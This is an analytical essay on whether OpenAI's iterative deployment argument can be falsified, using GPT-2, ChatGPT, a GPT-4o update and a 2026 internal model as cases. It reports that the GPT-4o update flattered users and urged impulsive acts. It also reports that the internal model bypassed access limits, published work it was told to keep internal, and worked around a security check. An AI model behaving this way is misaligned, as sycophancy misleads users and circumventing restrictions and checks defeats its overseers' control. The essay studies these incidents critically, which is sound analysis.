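# What Evidence Could Falsify the Iterative Deployment Argument

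## What does the iterative deployment argument claim?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems in steps and using the lessons of each to prepare for the next. Its best-known proponent is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the iterative deployment argument, releasing early is safer because developers learn from real use how their systems fail, and the public and its institutions get time to adjust. The world should therefore be better prepared for very powerful AI than if developers had kept their systems to themselves until late. Before OpenAI adopted this view, it held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that this worry was misplaced in retrospect but led the company to iterative deployment.

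The main early text is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems on the way to AGI to avoid a situation in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong and that the best decisions would depend on a path nobody could foresee. Releasing systems and quickly correcting problems would therefore work better than planning without that experience. OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition would give people time to try the systems for themselves, economies time to adapt, and governments time to put regulation in place.

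OpenAI did not number its premises, but the argument needs four:

1. The learning claim: real use shows developers failures that testing misses, in time to fix them for later systems.
2. The adaptation claim: early release gives people and institutions time to adjust before more capable systems arrive.
3. The gradualness claim: early release makes the arrival of powerful AI smoother than a later release would.
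4. The repairability claim: the failures of early systems are small enough to put right.

The conclusion is that early, stepwise release is a safer policy than the alternatives.

### The case for each premise

The learning claim starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that no amount of laboratory work will predict every way people use or abuse a system. A company that serves its models from its own computers can monitor for misuse, act on it, and build safeguards against the abuses people actually attempt.

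In the same month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave a shorter version in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Brockman worried that a developer could be wrong about what its system will do, with nothing in the laboratory exposing the mistake, and he argued that only "early and frequent contact with reality" would reveal it. He also suggested that developers could release successive checkpoints of one training run (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), so that users would get a series of slightly better systems instead of rare, large upgrades. Analytics India Magazine, reporting on the statement, included a doubt from Serge Toarca, the chief executive of ParseHub, who pointed out that OpenAI tests its models only on their output. If he is right, release lets people see many more outputs but does little to expose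 a fault that does not yet show in them.

Outside OpenAI, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the historical case in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the laboratory SSI. Patel could think of no engineering discipline in which people made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. He argued that aeroplanes crash less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these systems, saw them fail and fixed them. That seems right about finding and fixing faults, but it gives less support to the claim that the fixes will come in time. Aviation had decades to correct itself, whereas the learning claim requires the correction to arrive before the next, more capable system does. The claim also requires the correction to carry over to that system, and OpenAI concedes in *How we think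 about safety and alignment* (2025) that insights from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The adaptation claim is about the rest of society. Altman restated it in April 2026, saying that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability. Sutskever told Patel that release might help because people who read an essay about what AI will do find it interesting and move on, while people who watch an AI do it react quite differently. His company, SSI, had planned by default to take a "straight shot" at superintelligence, with no products along the way, but he said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. His testimony carries some extra weight because it goes against that plan, though he hedged on whether it would change. However,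 he described only how people come to notice a capability, and a school or court can notice one years before it has a working response.

The primary texts contain less argument about gradualness than they appear to. The claim that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one is separate from the claim that early release produces a gradual transition. The 2023 essay gives reasons for the first claim but mostly assumes the second.

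Proponents rarely state outright that mistakes can be repaired. They imply it, as when OpenAI hopes that people can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The closest to an explicit defence comes from Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who sits on Microsoft's board and was an early investor in OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation, he offered the car as a precedent. People drove, everyone saw what happened, and seatbelts eventually became compulsory over the industry's objections. This precedent suggests that the system as a whole can be repaired, although the repair came too late for those who died before seatbelts. It also depends on the fact that no single crash could do more than local damage. Hoffman did not extend it to the careless publication of model weights, the numbers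 that make up a trained model. He opposed that because someone could rework a published model to give advice on making anthrax. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, a company can no longer withdraw the model as it could if the model ran only on its own machines.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before he resigned, thinks the period when mistakes were tolerable is over. In an October 2026 Atlantic essay, summarised in CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he called for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Both sides of the dispute cite aviation, Patel for what engineers learn from crashes and Robinson for the industry's care in preventing them, and airlines depend on both. An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson that the company pauses training or holds back models when it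 needs to slow down.

### Continuous progress and capability overhang

Whether lessons from one system apply to the next depends on how AI progresses. Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, so that its failures resemble those already seen. It is discontinuous if one system is far more capable than everything before it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when toy systems would give way to world-changing ones. On that view, today's systems are only practice for that moment, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI said it had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this second view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment becomes a safety measure.

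A continuous transition can still happen faster than any legislature can act. OpenAI itself expected that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages", when adaptation would matter most.

Smooth progress inside a company also doesn't guarantee smooth progress for the public. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI launched it the following March. So for about seven months, outsiders formed their picture of AI from weaker systems than OpenAI already had.

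A gap like that is a small example of capability overhang, meaning unused potential that someone could release suddenly. It can come from finished models that a developer keeps to itself, or from abilities in a public model that nobody has yet worked out how to use. Another source is chips that pile up while developers train smaller systems than the hardware would allow. This is called a compute overhang, and it lets someone make a large, sudden jump later. In 2023, many of OpenAI's leaders thought the safest combination was a short wait for AGI followed by slow progress beyond it, partly because a short wait would leave less spare computing power for such a jump.

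The hardware overhang argument supplies the causal link that the gradualness claim otherwise lacks, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It is a reason not to halt the training of large models while chip factories keep running. It has little bearing on a developer who trains a model on schedule and releases it a year late, because the overhang would then be the withheld model, not the hardware. It also assumes that deployment doesn't affect the supply of chips, although a popular product might pay for many more of them.

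### What the conclusion cannot do without

The argument depends most on the premise that damage from early releases can be repaired. If an early release can do irreparable damage, the lessons from it come too late to prevent that damage, and iterative deployment becomes a gamble that no such failure will happen before developers have learned how to prevent it.

Learning and adaptation are the benefits for which anyone would accept the risks of release, so the argument fails if release produces neither, but it could hold if release produces only one. A developer might defend release just for the reports of failures it learns from, or just because release alerts governments.

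The role of gradualness is less clear. If early release had no effect on when later systems arrive, the other premises could still support the conclusion. But if early release brought later systems forward, it would take away time that adjustment and repair require, and showing that people learn a lot from each release would not be enough to support the conclusion.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Release can also do harm. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that it could help malicious actors, disrupt society and the economy, and accelerate an unsafe race. OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. To reach the conclusion, a proponent must also judge that the benefits of iterative deployment exceed its harms by a wider margin than under any other policy. Most of the disagreement is probably about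 this unstated judgment.

### Safer than what?

Iterative deployment has three main alternatives. With later release, a developer finishes a system and keeps studying it before anyone outside the company can use it. With staged access, the developer first gives the system to a limited group, inside or outside the company, and widens access later. With slower development, everyone, including the developer, gets the more capable system later.

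OpenAI has used or endorsed something like each of them. In a 2023 post, it said it had held GPT-4 back for more than six months to make it safer, and described its ordinary practice as release to "a steadily broadening group of people". In 2025 it foresaw models so risky that it might restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools an AI had developed and not the AI itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, ties the pace of development to new safeguards. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks later, describes a model that can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI concluded that such a model required stronger safeguards.

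This flexibility may be good policy, but it makes the argument hard to test. If staged access, a six-month delay and a slower training schedule all count as iterative deployment, there is no alternative left to compare its safety with. However, in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman told students that more capable models would call for deploying "even more iteratively", with smaller steps and a tighter feedback loop, and admitted that it was not obvious how to do so.

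The straight shot appeals because a company with nothing to sell escapes the "rat race" and its trade-offs. But when Patel pressed him on the plan, Sutskever said he would still release the result gradually, because any plan would include some gradualism. The open question is what to release first. On this view, almost nobody opposes releasing in steps, and the parties disagree about how capable the first public system should be and how long to wait between releases.

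The comparison with rivals also separates two claims that proponents tend to make together. The descriptive claim is that release has aided adaptation. OpenAI made a version of it in 2023, when it said iterative deployment had brought various groups into the conversation about AI more effectively than if they had never used the tools. The strategic claim is that release is better than the alternatives, as when OpenAI called deploying successive systems "the best way to carefully steward AGI into existence". The descriptive claim can be true while the strategic one is false. If release helps a parliament pass a sensible law on chatbots two years after first encountering them, the descriptive claim is true in that case. The strategic claim also depends on the counterfactual, what would have happened under a different release policy. We can't tell from the law alone whether the parliament would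 have done better with a later release and four years of warning.

### Three meanings of deployment

The word "deployment" is also ambiguous. It can mean public release to anyone who signs up, access for selected outsiders such as security firms or invited testers, or limited use by the company's own staff on real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets different safeguards for internal and external deployment: alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale outside it.

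A case from July 2026 shows why the difference matters. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a few internal users tried a model trained for long-running tasks, and it failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

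This is decent evidence for the learning claim, since use revealed what testing had missed. But the use was internal, so the episode provides no evidence about whether public release helps society adapt. If anything, it somewhat supports the case for staged access, because OpenAI learned the lesson without releasing the model to anyone outside the company.

### What it means to falsify a claim

To falsify a claim is to observe something that the claim rules out. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific claims are the ones that can be refuted in this way. A true claim can still be falsifiable, because it only has to rule out something that someone could in principle observe.

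A single observation seldom refutes a claim about policy. Wearing a seatbelt is safer even though some people die wearing one, because "safer" describes risk across many journeys. Similarly, one bad release would not refute the iterative deployment argument, nor would one harmless release establish it. Evidence can still count against a claim by degrees if the claim makes some outcomes less likely than others. The descriptive claim is hard to falsify because a single case in which release helped someone adapt is enough to make it true. The strategic claim is hard to falsify because nobody has observed what would have happened under the rival policy. The four premises are easier to test. For example, if the adaptation claim is right, institutions should have working responses to one generation of systems before a much more capable generation arrives, and an observer can check whether they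 do.

Observers can check more of the argument when its proponents state it precisely. OpenAI has put no figure on "gradual", on "relatively low" stakes, or on the time society needs. In 2025 it said it was open to being wrong about both how it expected progress to unfold and its approach. When Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that the company's philosophy was to decide based on empirical evidence and not on theories about the future, Brockman did not object. Sutskever went a little further with Patel and called some of his expectations predictions. He said that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, fierce competitors will start to collaborate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become "much more paranoid". He gave no dates, but an observer could at least find that these things had not happened.

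## How have both good and bad outcomes been read as support?

OpenAI's record from 2019 to 2026 includes two episodes that seemed to turn out well and two that went wrong. The company released GPT-2 in stages without visible harm, and society appeared to cope when it later launched ChatGPT. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, and in 2026 it paused an internal model that had got around its restrictions. Proponents have found some support for iterative deployment in all four. This need not be a mistake, because a harmless release and a quickly corrected failure bear on different premises. But it matters whether anyone had said beforehand what result would count against the strategy.

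### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-2 but would release only a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It hoped few organisations would copy the work at first, and that researchers would use the time to discuss what such systems might do.

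In May OpenAI moved to what it called staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), then one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the larger versions under agreements with the company.

In August, OpenAI came closest to stating a test in advance. It wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model within a few months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, likewise wrote on OpenAI's behalf that misuse in the wild would affect the timing of its releases, but neither document gave a threshold.

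By November the evidence was mixed. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of the partners, had shown that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had released larger models. In a Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI released the full model, saying this small difference had made it more inclined to do so.

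The decision was defensible, but it shows how one release can affect the evidence for the next. The version published in May had scored 6.07, so most of the rise in credibility had happened by August, and the last step looked small compared with what was already public.

OpenAI's monitoring for misuse could also have missed the most capable actors. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found that talk of misusing GPT-2 came from people with little technical understanding and had declined by mid-May. They thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted it. They acknowledged that they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

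Most critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to release more. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) recorded a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, some of whom thought the company was after publicity. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, so independent researchers could not study the risks or look for ways to reduce them. In an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, The Gradient asked OpenAI to release the model itself.

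In 2025, six years later, OpenAI partly agreed with them, attributing the "outsized caution" it had shown with GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, disputed this. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he called the launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Brundage said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on thinking AGI would come suddenly.

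The documents from 2019 mostly favour Brundage. In May, OpenAI said staged release would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage, which is close to its later description of iterative deployment. The dangers it named were ones such as fake news and spam, not AGI. However, his "100%" is too strong, because the February announcement contained no plan for further stages. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had revised its stance in May after first withholding the model.

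Altman gave a third account in April 2026, in which misplaced worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he counted among "the most important things we've figured out". OpenAI in 2025 had treated GPT-2 as a contrast to the strategy, while Brundage treats it as an early instance. All three accounts present the strategy favorably, though they differ on whether OpenAI was following it with GPT-2.

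Brundage's main complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's version of the history implied that concerns are alarmist and that a company should keep shipping unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a "very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". The AI blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, because nobody in 2019 understood what releasing the full model might do. This seems right, since a harmless release doesn't show that caution was unreasonable given what people knew beforehand.

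thezvi also writes that OpenAI tested its theory "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". That is only partly true of GPT-2. OpenAI could have stopped before publishing the next version, but it could not recall the versions that people had already downloaded.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, says in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on its list eventually happened, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out much later, and with milder effects than he had expected. He thinks the most disruptive use has probably been one the list left out, which is people churning out low-grade text for money. On this account, OpenAI foresaw many of the right dangers but misjudged their timing and severity. If so, the harmless release of GPT-2 is weak evidence about how safe it would be to release a much more capable model.

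Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back was counterproductive, because departing from the norm of openness made other people keen to prove OpenAI wrong, and they built and released similar systems. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that one researcher, Connor Leahy, announced he had replicated the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after discussions with other researchers.

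Clark names GROVER, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and CTRL, from Salesforce, as products of this backlash. But he also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report, which cited GROVER as a sign that other laboratories were adopting a similarly cautious approach and noted that Salesforce had published CTRL along with an analysis of its social implications. So five years after OpenAI listed the two systems as examples of responsible publication, Clark described them as part of a reaction against its caution. He offers this later view only as a suspicion, and nobody can check how many replications would have appeared after an ordinary release.

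### ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 a few months later. Altman told TIME that society was capable of adapting to increasingly powerful AI, saying, "We can manage this." In 2023 the magazine wrote that the two releases had "proved him right, at least so far".

TIME supported this verdict by noting that lawmakers had begun to discuss regulation seriously, the American and British governments had announced new AI initiatives, and the G7 countries had announced a plan to coordinate on guardrails. It also noted that people were gradually learning to use the tools for work, education and fun. This is decent evidence that a public release can get governments' attention quickly. But most of these developments are conversations and announcements, which come before a working response and sometimes don't lead to one. Nearly every new product also meets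 TIME's own standard, which was that humanity had adapted "without collapsing in on itself".

The magazine also credited OpenAI for announcing that it would devote 20% of its computing power to controlling AI systems far smarter than people. Nolan recalls that half a dozen people familiar with the team responsible told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI never kept this commitment. Their account is a reason to distrust verdicts on a company's approach reached within a year, when part of the record still consists of promises, though it has no direct bearing on what ChatGPT did to society.

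Neither TIME's article nor OpenAI's 2025 account of ChatGPT's launch mentions a test set beforehand. OpenAI's main early statement of the argument, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, appeared about three months after the launch.

In 2025 OpenAI called ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for many in the field, without claiming that the launch had vindicated the company. Those who expected AI to progress in sudden jumps saw the launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn. If people's prior expectations explain their verdicts, as the comparison suggests, the launch did little to settle which expectation was right. OpenAI nevertheless went on to treat deployment as an aid to safety, on the grounds that progress is continuous.

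thezvi replied that this comparison leaves out the main effects of ChatGPT. It was a "starting gun" for much greater use of AI, interest in it and spending on it. It also brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. None of these effects has much to do with whether progress is continuous. A person could therefore agree with OpenAI about continuity, accept that users and governments had adapted well, and still think that the launch had made things more dangerous by speeding up the field.

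thezvi is not an opponent of release. He agrees that, with proper precautions, making models available is currently helpful on net. However, he says iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". That would require some observation on which they would stop, which is what TIME's verdict and the inkblot comparison both lack.

In Nolan's article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, went further and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when developers release systems very often and change little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. Trager's objection is more useful for testing the argument, because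 observers can check how much successive releases differ.

Altman has sounded less sure since 2023. Fore (2025), in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*, reports on his appearance on The Tonight Show in December 2025, when more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Altman said he was worried about the rate of change and that the world had never adopted another technology so fast. He said "you could imagine us getting that wrong" about introducing AI in a way that gives people time to adapt and have a say. He was conceding doubt about the adaptation claim itself, but he didn't describe what getting it wrong would look like, so observers have little to check. He still had "no doubt" that people would figure out new jobs.

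### The GPT-4o update, 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

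Before launch, the update did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the automated and A/B test results instead, which it later said was "the wrong call".

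OpenAI concluded that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. The company did not mention iterative deployment by name, but these conclusions make up a large part of the learning claim. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch.

The case roughly matches what the learning claim predicts. Within days, wide use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had let through, and the company then withdrew the update and changed its procedures. However, OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off before the launch, and a test for sycophancy might have shown what it was. The episode is therefore good evidence that the company's testing was incomplete, but weaker evidence that it had to release the update to find the fault.

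Feedback from users probably also helped to cause the failure and to hide it until wider use exposed it. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on what users liked, and it failed to reveal the fault. A proponent can reply that OpenAI was measuring the wrong things and has learned to measure better ones. That's fair, but it means the learning claim depends on what a developer measures, and more users won't help if the measure rewards flattery.

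Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to have deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. These judgements are compatible, because a company can learn well from a failure it should have prevented.

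OpenAI already had a standard for the model's behaviour, the Model Spec, and the update fell short of it. But that tested the product, not the policy of releasing products in steps. The company's promises after the rollback are a little more useful for testing the policy. It committed to blocking launches because of testers' doubts even when A/B tests look good, and outsiders could hold it to that if they learned about the doubts.

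### The long-running model, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI said that the trouble with its internal model for long-running tasks had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

The failures came from the model's persistence. According to OpenAI, earlier models that hit a restriction would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it bypassed the limits on its access to the outside world and published work it had instructions to share only internally. In another it worked around a security check and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so. Each step in a long session could look acceptable even when OpenAI would never have approved the outcome.

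Besides new tests, OpenAI added further training and a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had begun restoring access. These results are encouraging, but they come only from OpenAI, which gave no figures for the replay and acknowledged that the model would not necessarily repeat the same behaviour each time.

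OpenAI's explanation of why things went well supports staged access more directly than early public release. OpenAI said it could identify the problems, pause the model and strengthen the safeguards because the deployment was limited and monitored. Someone who wanted OpenAI to wait longer before releasing its systems to the public could cite that explanation. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, OpenAI found out what was wrong only after releasing the update to general users.

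OpenAI may also not have needed real use to find all of these failures. One appeared during an internal evaluation, when the model published its work while OpenAI was measuring its performance on a public research benchmark. Longer and more realistic tests might therefore have revealed similar problems before any employee relied on the model, and OpenAI now intends to test its models over longer sessions.

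The same incident bears on whether mistakes can be repaired. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did no harm, because the method was a useful way to train a small language model. But it shows that a model in monitored internal use can have effects outside the company that nobody can reverse.

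OpenAI did not point to any result set in advance that would have counted against its strategy. It paused the model, but a pause is a safeguard within iterative deployment, not a test of it. Three months earlier Altman had written: "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct." A release without problems is consistent with that statement, and so is a failure that OpenAI soon fixes. A failure that OpenAI is slow to fix or doesn't learn from would contradict it, but Altman did not say how slow would be too slow.

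| Case | What happened | Reading in favour | Objection | Test stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months and saw no strong evidence of misuse | Altman: the worry was misplaced but led to iterative deployment. Brundage: the release was already an example of it | Brundage: OpenAI's later account makes reasonable caution look alarmist. Clark: the misuses came later, with better systems | Partly. A partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan, with no threshold |
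| ChatGPT, 2022 | Use spread very fast and governments announced AI initiatives | TIME: the releases proved Altman right so far | thezvi: the main effect was to set off a surge of interest and spending | TIME and OpenAI mention none |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update within days | OpenAI: real use helps to spot what tests miss | Adler: the model went against OpenAI's own stated goals for it | For the model's behaviour, in the Model Spec, but not for the strategy |
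| Long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI paused internal use, added safeguards and restored limited access | OpenAI: the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment | Use was internal, so the case favours staged access over early public release | OpenAI mentions none |

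## Does an argument that fits every outcome say anything?

Proponents have read both harmless releases and corrected failures as support for iterative deployment. That is a fault only if they would have read every other result as support too. Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on how he came to his views, recalls meeting this habit in Vienna in 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case. Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority, explained the case with ease, although he had not seen the child. He said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

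### What a claim has to rule out

Popper worried that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Since the theory fits both cases equally well, neither helps us decide whether it is true.

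Unlike Adler's theory, Einstein's theory of gravitation made a prediction that could have turned out wrong. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift, but if it had clearly been absent, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events. He also thought a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one that people unfamiliar with the theory would have expected to fail.

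"Release aids adaptation" can be read as the descriptive claim that release has helped someone adapt, or as the adaptation claim, which requires institutions to be ready before more capable systems arrive. Very few outcomes would contradict the descriptive claim, far fewer than would contradict the adaptation claim, and much of the evidence that proponents cite supports only the descriptive one. For example, almost anyone would have expected governments to announce AI initiatives after ChatGPT spread, including people who thought the launch was a mistake, so the announcements were not much of a test.

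Popper thought theories could escape refutation in different ways. He considered Freud's and Adler's theories untestable from the start. Marx's theory of history had made testable predictions, but when these failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Astrologers made their prophecies so vague that they could hardly fail. Altman's promise to "course-correct" is most like the astrologers' prophecies. Its vagueness is the easiest of these problems to fix, because he would only have to add a deadline.

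### Blaming an assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a problem with this view decades before Popper's lecture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, scientists can't derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone. They have to add auxiliary assumptions, such as how their instruments work and what else might affect the result. If the prediction fails, they know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

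Duhem's example was a test of whether light consists of particles. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault's experiment indicated the opposite. Duhem argued that physicists could still have believed that light consists of particles and changed some other assumption about how they behave. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine thesis. He held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others.

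Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein explained it with general relativity.

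Suppose a proponent uses the adaptation claim to predict that schools will have a reliable way to assess students' own work before the next large jump in AI's writing ability. If the jump comes and schools are not ready, the proponent can keep the claim and blame any of the assumptions behind the prediction.

| Assumption behind the prediction | How it could take the blame | What should be true if the excuse is right |
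|---|---|---|
| The early system resembled the next one | Schools prepared for chatbots, but the new system worked differently | Schools did have a working response to chatbots |
| The people who had to respond got to know the system | Students used it and examiners did not | Schools whose examiners used it responded sooner |
| Institutions had the money and authority to act | Schools knew what to do but could not afford it | Richer schools were ready |
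| The interval between systems was long enough | Rivals released a stronger system sooner than anyone expected | Schools were making progress and finished soon afterwards |
| The developer shared what it learned | It kept its data on student use to itself | Schools that obtained such data did better |
| Nothing unrelated got in the way | A strike or an epidemic took up the schools' attention | Schools that escaped the disruption were ready |
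| The observer measured the right thing | Schools had adapted in a way that the survey missed | Someone can point to what they did |

Each of these excuses could be true. The last column separates excuses that someone can check from those that only protect the claim. Astronomers could work out from the idea of an eighth planet where to point their telescopes, and an observer can likewise check "institutions were short of money" by looking at the institutions that were not. Imre Lakatos later built a method for judging whole research programmes around a similar distinction. If a proponent blames a different assumption after each failure and none of the excuses survives a check, confidence in the adaptation claim should fall.

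According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan made a related reply to Quine, that although it may be psychologically possible to keep any hypothesis whatever happens, that does not make it reasonable. Quine, according to the same source, would count even our rules for reasonable belief among the beliefs we can revise. This objection makes Laudan's reply less decisive as philosophy, but it is unlikely to matter to a regulator, who can use the ordinary rules of evidence without proving that nobody could ever revise them.

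Excuses also weaken a policy argument more than a physical theory. Astronomers could give up the assumption of seven planets and keep Newton's theory intact. But a proponent who blames slow institutions saves only the claim that release would help if institutions were faster, and release was supposed to prepare the slow ones. Blaming rivals can be worse, because if the release spurred them on, as thezvi thinks ChatGPT's did, their response is one of the policy's harms.

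### Why some outcome has to lower confidence

The Duhem-Quine thesis makes it hard to refute a theory conclusively, but inconclusive evidence can still be useful. The reference article *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* distinguishes the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the claim that evidence cannot even make it probable, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second. A failed prediction can make a theory less likely even if its defenders can explain the failure away.

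Bayesians treat a person's confidence in a claim as a probability. The prior is the probability before some piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. One consequence of probability theory is that the expected posterior must equal the prior. In other words, if a person takes each posterior they might end up with, weights it by how likely they are to end up there, and adds up the results, they must get the confidence they started with. For a claim H and a possible observation E:

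P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise confidence in the claim, not seeing it has to lower that confidence. If every possible outcome would raise someone's confidence, they should already have been more confident before looking.

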